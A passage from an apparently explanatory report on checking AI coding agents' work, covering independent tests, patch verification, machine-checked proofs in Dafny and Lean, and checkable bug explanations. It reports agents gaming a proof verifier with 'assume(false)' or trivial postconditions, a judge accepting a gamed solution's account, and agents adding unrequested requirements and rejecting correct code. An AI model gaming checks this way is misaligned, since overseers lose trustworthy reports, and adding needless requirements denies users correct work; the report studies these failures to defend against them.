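| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 33% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 67% | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | 44% | 68% | 39% |

Zhong and colleagues also looked at what agents did when their checks rejected the code. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually assumed the check was wrong, so they often accepted faulty code. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually assumed the code was wrong, so they caught nearly as many violations as before. But they also added requirements that nobody had asked for, and rejected the correct version more often.

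One remedy is to have a second author write the tests from the request without seeing the code. This author can be another model, or the same model with different instructions. In PBT-Bench, the best single combination of model and prompt reliably found 86.8% of the bugs, while all sixteen combinations together found 99.5%. Most of this improvement came from adding the tests that the same model wrote under the other prompt. But an ambiguous request can mislead both authors in the same way, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistake about what "median" means.

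### Checking a patch without seeing the request

A reviewer who knows what a patch should do may read that purpose into the code. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* using a method called RETRACE. A model first sees the patch and the record of the work that led to it, without the original bug report. It describes the problem the patch appears to solve, then compares that description with the report.

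Suppose a bug report asks for a median function to return the average of the two middle values, but an agent's patch makes it return the lower one. A reader who sees only the patch would probably infer that the function was supposed to return the lower value. Comparing that inference with the bug report exposes the mistake, even if the agent's message says the function now averages the two values.

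RETRACE also reconstructs the agent's reasoning from the report and the record, without the patch, and checks whether the patch implements that reasoning. If either comparison finds a mismatch, the agent receives specific advice and revises its patch. Li and colleagues compared RETRACE with Self-Refine, in which the model reviews the patch alongside the original report.

| Model and harness | Problems | Agent alone | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
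|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, mini-SWE-agent | 500 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 500 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | 120 | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5, OpenHands | 120 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

RETRACE solved the most problems in all four settings. With GPT-5 mini in OpenHands, though, ordinary review produced most of the improvement, and RETRACE solved only four more problems than it did. On a sample of 120 problems in mini-SWE-agent, each half of the method alone raised GPT-5 mini's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, and the whole method raised it to 60.8%.

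The check is less independent than the title suggests, because the model that wrote the patch also reconstructs the problem. The record of its work may also contain hints about the report's contents. Each result comes from a single run, and the score is the share of patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, so flaws in those tests affect it. The results show that the advice helped agents pass more tests, but they don't fully establish that the model's verdicts were right.

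### Human and model reviewers

Human review is also an imperfect standard. METR's maintainers asked for changes to about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. Some of these requests may reflect changed standards or the missing automatic checks. But the maintainers rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of the requests probably concerned details on which reviewers differ.

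Reviewers also accept faulty code. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition examined fixes that projects had already merged, and its reference solution differed from the merged version in 80% of the tasks. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code. A person confirmed it, and Cognition then reported it to the project.

An explanation can help a reviewer find the important part of a change, but it can also mislead the reviewer, as when a model judge accepted Claude Opus 4.1's account of its gamed solution. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, measured a related effect on models that fix bugs. They generated explanations of 12 bugs from many combinations of code, tests and error messages, and scored each on six criteria, including whether it identified the problem and gave a coherent chain of causes. They then asked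 the models to fix the bugs with and without the explanations.

Models fixed more bugs with high-scoring explanations. They sometimes did worse with the lowest-scoring explanations than with none. Explanations based on the code and the failing test were better than those based on long, general material, which tended to be vague.

This experiment doesn't settle whether a persuasive explanation makes people miss faults. The harmful explanations had low scores, whereas the danger in review is an explanation that reads well but is wrong. Porbeck and colleagues also studied models trying to fix a known failure, while a reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong. A direct test would give two groups of programmers the same faulty patches, one group with the agent's explanations and one without, and count the faults each group missed.

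## Machine-checked proof and explanations written so that they can be checked

A persuasive explanation can mislead a reviewer but not a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proof without using the agent's explanation of it.

### How a program is proved correct

A formal proof of a program involves four things:

- **The specification** states what the program must do, in a language precise enough for a computer. It usually has a precondition, which inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy.
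- **The code** is the program itself.
- **The proof** shows that the code meets the specification for every input that the precondition allows.
- **The checker** is a program that goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step is valid.

A sound checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, call this design a natural fit for AI, since a small trusted core checks proofs from an untrusted source.

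Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove code correct automatically, using hints in the program. Verus does the same for Rust, a language popular for systems software. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, in which the author builds the proof in steps and a small program called the kernel checks it.

### A specification for the median

Suppose an agent offers to prove its median function correct using the specification "the output is an element of the list". A function that always returns the first element is wrong but satisfies this specification, as does the faulty version that returns 10 for the list 4, 10. The correct function doesn't satisfy it, because the median of that list is 7, which isn't an element.

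The rule from the property-based test, that at most half the values lie below the result and at most half above it, is better. For a list of odd length, only the middle value satisfies it. But for 4 and 10, it allows every number from 4 to 10. To require 7, the specification has to refer to the sorted list. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```dafny
ghost predicate Sorted(s: seq<real>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
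}

ghost predicate IsMedian(m: real, a: seq<real>)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  exists s: seq<real> ::
    |s| == |a| && multiset(s) == multiset(a) && Sorted(s) &&
    m == (if |s| % 2 == 1 then s[|s| / 2]
          else (s[|s| / 2 - 1] + s[|s| / 2]) / 2.0)
}

method Median(a: seq<real>) returns (m: real)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures IsMedian(m, a)
```

In words, m is the median of a if some sorted list s has the same values as a, and m is the middle value of s or the average of its two middle values. The `multiset` condition requires each value to appear equally often in both lists. Without it, every output would count as a median, because s could consist entirely of copies of m. If the condition compared only which values appear, 5 would count as a median of 1, 1, 5, because s could be 1, 5, 5.

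The line `requires |a| > 0` excludes empty lists, so the proof doesn't cover them. Dafny rejects any call to `Median` unless it can prove that the list has at least one element, but Python has no such check. A developer who wants a particular result for an empty list, such as "no value", has to add it to the specification.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the sorting routine returns the same values in ascending order, usually with a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after each round of a loop. The second takes that sorted list as s and shows that the code returns what the specification requires, which is the middle value if the length is odd and the average of the middle two if it is even. Every length is odd or even, so the proof covers all lists, which no number of passing tests could do. For the version that returns the upper middle value, the second step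 would have to show that this value equals the average of the middle two. No valid proof exists, because for 4 and 10 the upper value is 10 and the average is 7.

Once the checker accepts the proof, a developer no longer needs to read the code to know that it returns the median. The agent can even replace sorting with quickselect, as long as it supplies a new proof. But the developer still has to read the specification, because the checker would also accept a proof that code returning the first element meets the specification "returns an element of the list". The developer can test the specification by confirming that it accepts 7 as the median of the list 4, 10 and rejects 10.

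### How well models write proved code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof, which they called "vericoding". Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the proof checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by that model | Solved by at least one model |
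|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The study's headline rates, shown in the last column, overstate what a developer using one model could have expected. The tasks were also small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines.

Models tried to game this evaluator too. Some wrote `assume(false)`, which tells the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others replaced the postcondition with `true`. The researchers blocked both tricks. In a sample of successful solutions, they found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. In about a quarter of the sampled successes, then, the model had proved something other than what the task's designers intended.

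Larger programs are harder to verify because their proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for whole repositories, points out that a change to one function can invalidate proofs throughout the project. But progress in 2026 was rapid. In slides from March, de Moura (*Lean*, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed its test suite and then proved the code correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperformed systems built specifically to write proofs.

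By autumn, agents had completed much larger projects:

| Project | What the proofs cover | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| xv6 | A small operating-system kernel used for teaching | 1.6 million lines of Rocq |
| AlphaProof Code | Security of Signal's messaging protocol in compiled code | 6.5 million lines of Lean |
| Anthropic and Theorem | Memory safety of 123 open-source libraries in compiled code | About 180 million lines of Rocq |

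Rocq is a proof assistant similar to Lean. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) explains that the xv6 proofs hardly matter to a reader, as long as Rocq accepts them and the top-level theorem is the right one.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest of these projects. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the programs fail. A binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library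 libexpat.

A proof of this kind covers every input up to that size but, like fuzzing, misses wrong answers that cause no failure. The team went further with the Linux kernel's zlib code and had Claude prove that the code follows the published standard for the format.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved stronger properties of Signal's code, such as that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of what each processor instruction does. Those 26,000 lines are still a lot to review. The proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

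Machine-checked proof now takes much less effort than it used to. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes using coding agents to write and verify security software in the language Ada/SPARK, estimates that the effort fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. At that rate, a proof project that once took 20 months would take between two weeks and a month. The estimate comes from one team's experience with its own programs, so it may not hold for other kinds of software.

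### When the theorem is not the one intended

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Mathematicians who use Lean have the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more.

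In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a definition can state a claim without proving it. This particular mistake can't produce false assurance, since Lean would reject any attempted proof.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a theorem that every prime number p is odd, assuming that p = 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem has no cases to check and is very easy to prove. Similarly, if the median function's precondition accidentally required a list to be both non-empty and shorter than one element, every program would satisfy the specification.

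The checked theorem may also be only part of the result. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covers more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the paper could easily assume that it covers the whole proof.

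Even a correct theorem statement can be hard to read. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is the proof. This makes sense for a classification, because a mistake in describing one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list, and the theorem would then be false and could not be proved. A proof is much less reassuring for software, where a common mistake is to require too little, which makes the proof easier.

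Someone also has to run the checker. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Until then, an outsider could not confirm the report that the proof compiled.

### What else the proof takes for granted

A proof may rest on axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) recommends looking at that list, because one optional axiom makes the result depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

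The kernel can have bugs too. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a programming error that let Lean's kernel accept a proof of a false statement, from which any other statement could be proved. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close expert supervision. A compiler bug could still affect that kernel, so Lean also includes a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

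Ordinary programs depend on compilers in the same way. A compiler bug can make the running program wrong even if a proof covers its source code. The work described in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) avoids this by verifying the compiled program, as the Signal and Anthropic projects do. The proof still assumes that the processor matches its formal description.

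Testing is still useful for checking such assumptions. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for code that runs inside the Linux kernel, and reports that the checker never crashed when run on about 64 million deliberately altered inputs. The paper notes that this testing can't strengthen the proof, but it can reveal whether a real compiler and real memory behave as the proof assumes.

The median specification also assumes exact arithmetic. Dafny's `real` numbers are exact, but the Python function's division can round large values, so the proof would not carry over to that function. Similarly, if an agent translates a program into Lean and proves the translation correct, the proof would not carry over to the original program if the translation differs from it.

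Faults also occur where verified code meets unverified code. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote verified programs to check the answers of automated solvers. One program passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict. It took independent review and further testing to find this fault, after the agent's own checks had all passed. In another case, a test meant to compare files compared none because the file names were wrong. The agent that made this mistake caught and reported it.

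Finally, a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. A median function that tried every ordering of a list until it found a sorted one would meet the specification, but it could be too slow to use, since a list of 20 values has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. In cryptography, a program can always return the right answer and still leak a secret key through small differences in how long it takes. A proof can address such leaks only if the specification covers timing.

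Gunton describes how several of these limits affected one project. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a Lean verification of core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The verification established strong security properties for those parts, but it had known limitations, and reviewers later found further gaps.

### Bug explanations that can be run

Most software has no formal specification, but parts of an explanation can still be precise enough to check. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) uses language models to explain a bug through three conditions. In the paper's example, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, defined two functions, f and g, and expected `f(g(2))` to evaluate to 16, but SymPy returned the expression unchanged.

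| Condition | What it describes | In the SymPy bug |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The inputs that trigger the bug | f(g(x)), for whole numbers x in a certain range |
| Infection | The faulty state inside the program | At a particular line, a function's argument is itself a function |
| Output | The visible symptom | The result is an expression instead of a number |

The input and output conditions form a Hoare triple, {I} P {O}, which means that if program P starts with an input that satisfies I and finishes, the result satisfies O. AutoCodeSherpa tests this but doesn't prove it. It generates many inputs that satisfy I, runs the faulty program on them, and checks that the symptom appears each time and that the infection condition holds during execution.

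This makes the explanation useful for judging a fix, because the symptom should disappear when the same test runs on the repaired program. AutoCodeSherpa rejected 123% more incorrect patches than the best earlier method. The input conditions were accurate 85.7% of the time, the infection conditions 79.7% and the output conditions 79.0%. A wrong condition could still lead a developer to reject a good patch or accept a bad one, but the developer can rerun the condition and see what it tests, which isn't possible with a sentence such as "the function handles nested calls incorrectly".

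### Rationales split into separate claims

Some requirements are hard to formalize. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) gives the example of a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. The program must return a whole-number risk score, a decision and a list of reasons. Its scoring must follow good practice in the field, and the reasons must not be speculative or accusatory.

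In one proposal, the agent writes its case for the code as a tree. The top claim is that the program meets the request. The agent splits this into smaller claims that would together imply it, and continues until each remaining claim is specific enough to check. Software then tests whether each step follows and verifies the most specific claims where it can. The developer gets a checklist of anything the software can't settle.

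The tree splits the requirement about the wording of the reasons into two claims. The first is that the program can output only seven particular sentences, which software can confirm from the code. The second is that none of the seven is speculative or accusatory, which a person has to judge. Reading seven sentences is much easier than reviewing the whole program. It is also worthwhile, because one of them, "Documented contextual factors may explain some observed activity", is arguably speculative.

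The published example contains another discrepancy. The request specifies a whole-number score, but the formal version in the rationale allows any real number, and the sample program calculates a score rounded to two decimal places. A verifier that checked only the formal version would miss this. Murphy and colleagues include the step from the request to its formal version in the developer's checklist, so a careful developer could catch the change. They describe this as ongoing work and have not yet tested whether engineers catch more errors with such checklists than by reading ordinary explanations.

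A valid tree can also be incomplete in practice if the developer approves a weak step. For example, the claim that the scoring follows good practice rests on four smaller claims, and only someone who knows the field can judge whether those four are enough.

### Justifications written with the code

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that coding systems should produce a justification with every program. People without programming experience should be able to follow it, and software should be able to check it against the code. One of their examples is a website that should accept only PNG images as profile pictures. A simplified version of the faulty code might be:

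```python
if not filename.endswith(".png"):
    log("Warning: not a PNG file")
save(filename, data)
```

A model might notice an `if` statement that checks a file's type and write that the program rejects other types, when it actually logs a warning and saves the file anyway. Xu and colleagues, who report no experiments, propose linking each part of the model's justification to the relevant lines of code, turning it into a logical rule, and comparing that rule with what the code does. During training, they would also reward a model for giving consistent justifications for programs that behave alike, such as one that doesn't check the file type and one that only logs a warning.

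They want a justification to match the program and also to reflect the model's internal process, and these two goals need different evidence. Comparing the rule with the code addresses the first goal. For the second, they rely on existing methods, such as changing the input or measuring the model's attention, which face the same difficulties as other attempts to establish what caused an output.

### Which accounts a proof can support

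A program description can be proved if someone can state it formally, as with "returns the median of any non-empty list". A proof of that statement doesn't show that the program "uses quickselect", because a different method could meet the same specification. A reader would have to check the method in the code or write a separate specification for it.

Machine-checked proof can help verify only a few of the claims in an agent's work report. An agent that reports a completed proof can supply the files, and anyone with enough computing power can run the checker. But checking whether the agent read every file it was asked to review requires looking at the transcript.

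Proving a program correct can't establish why an agent wrote it that way. The agent in the median example might have sorted the list because of the comment, because of the request for speed, or out of habit. All three causes could lead to identical code, and the same proof would then be valid.
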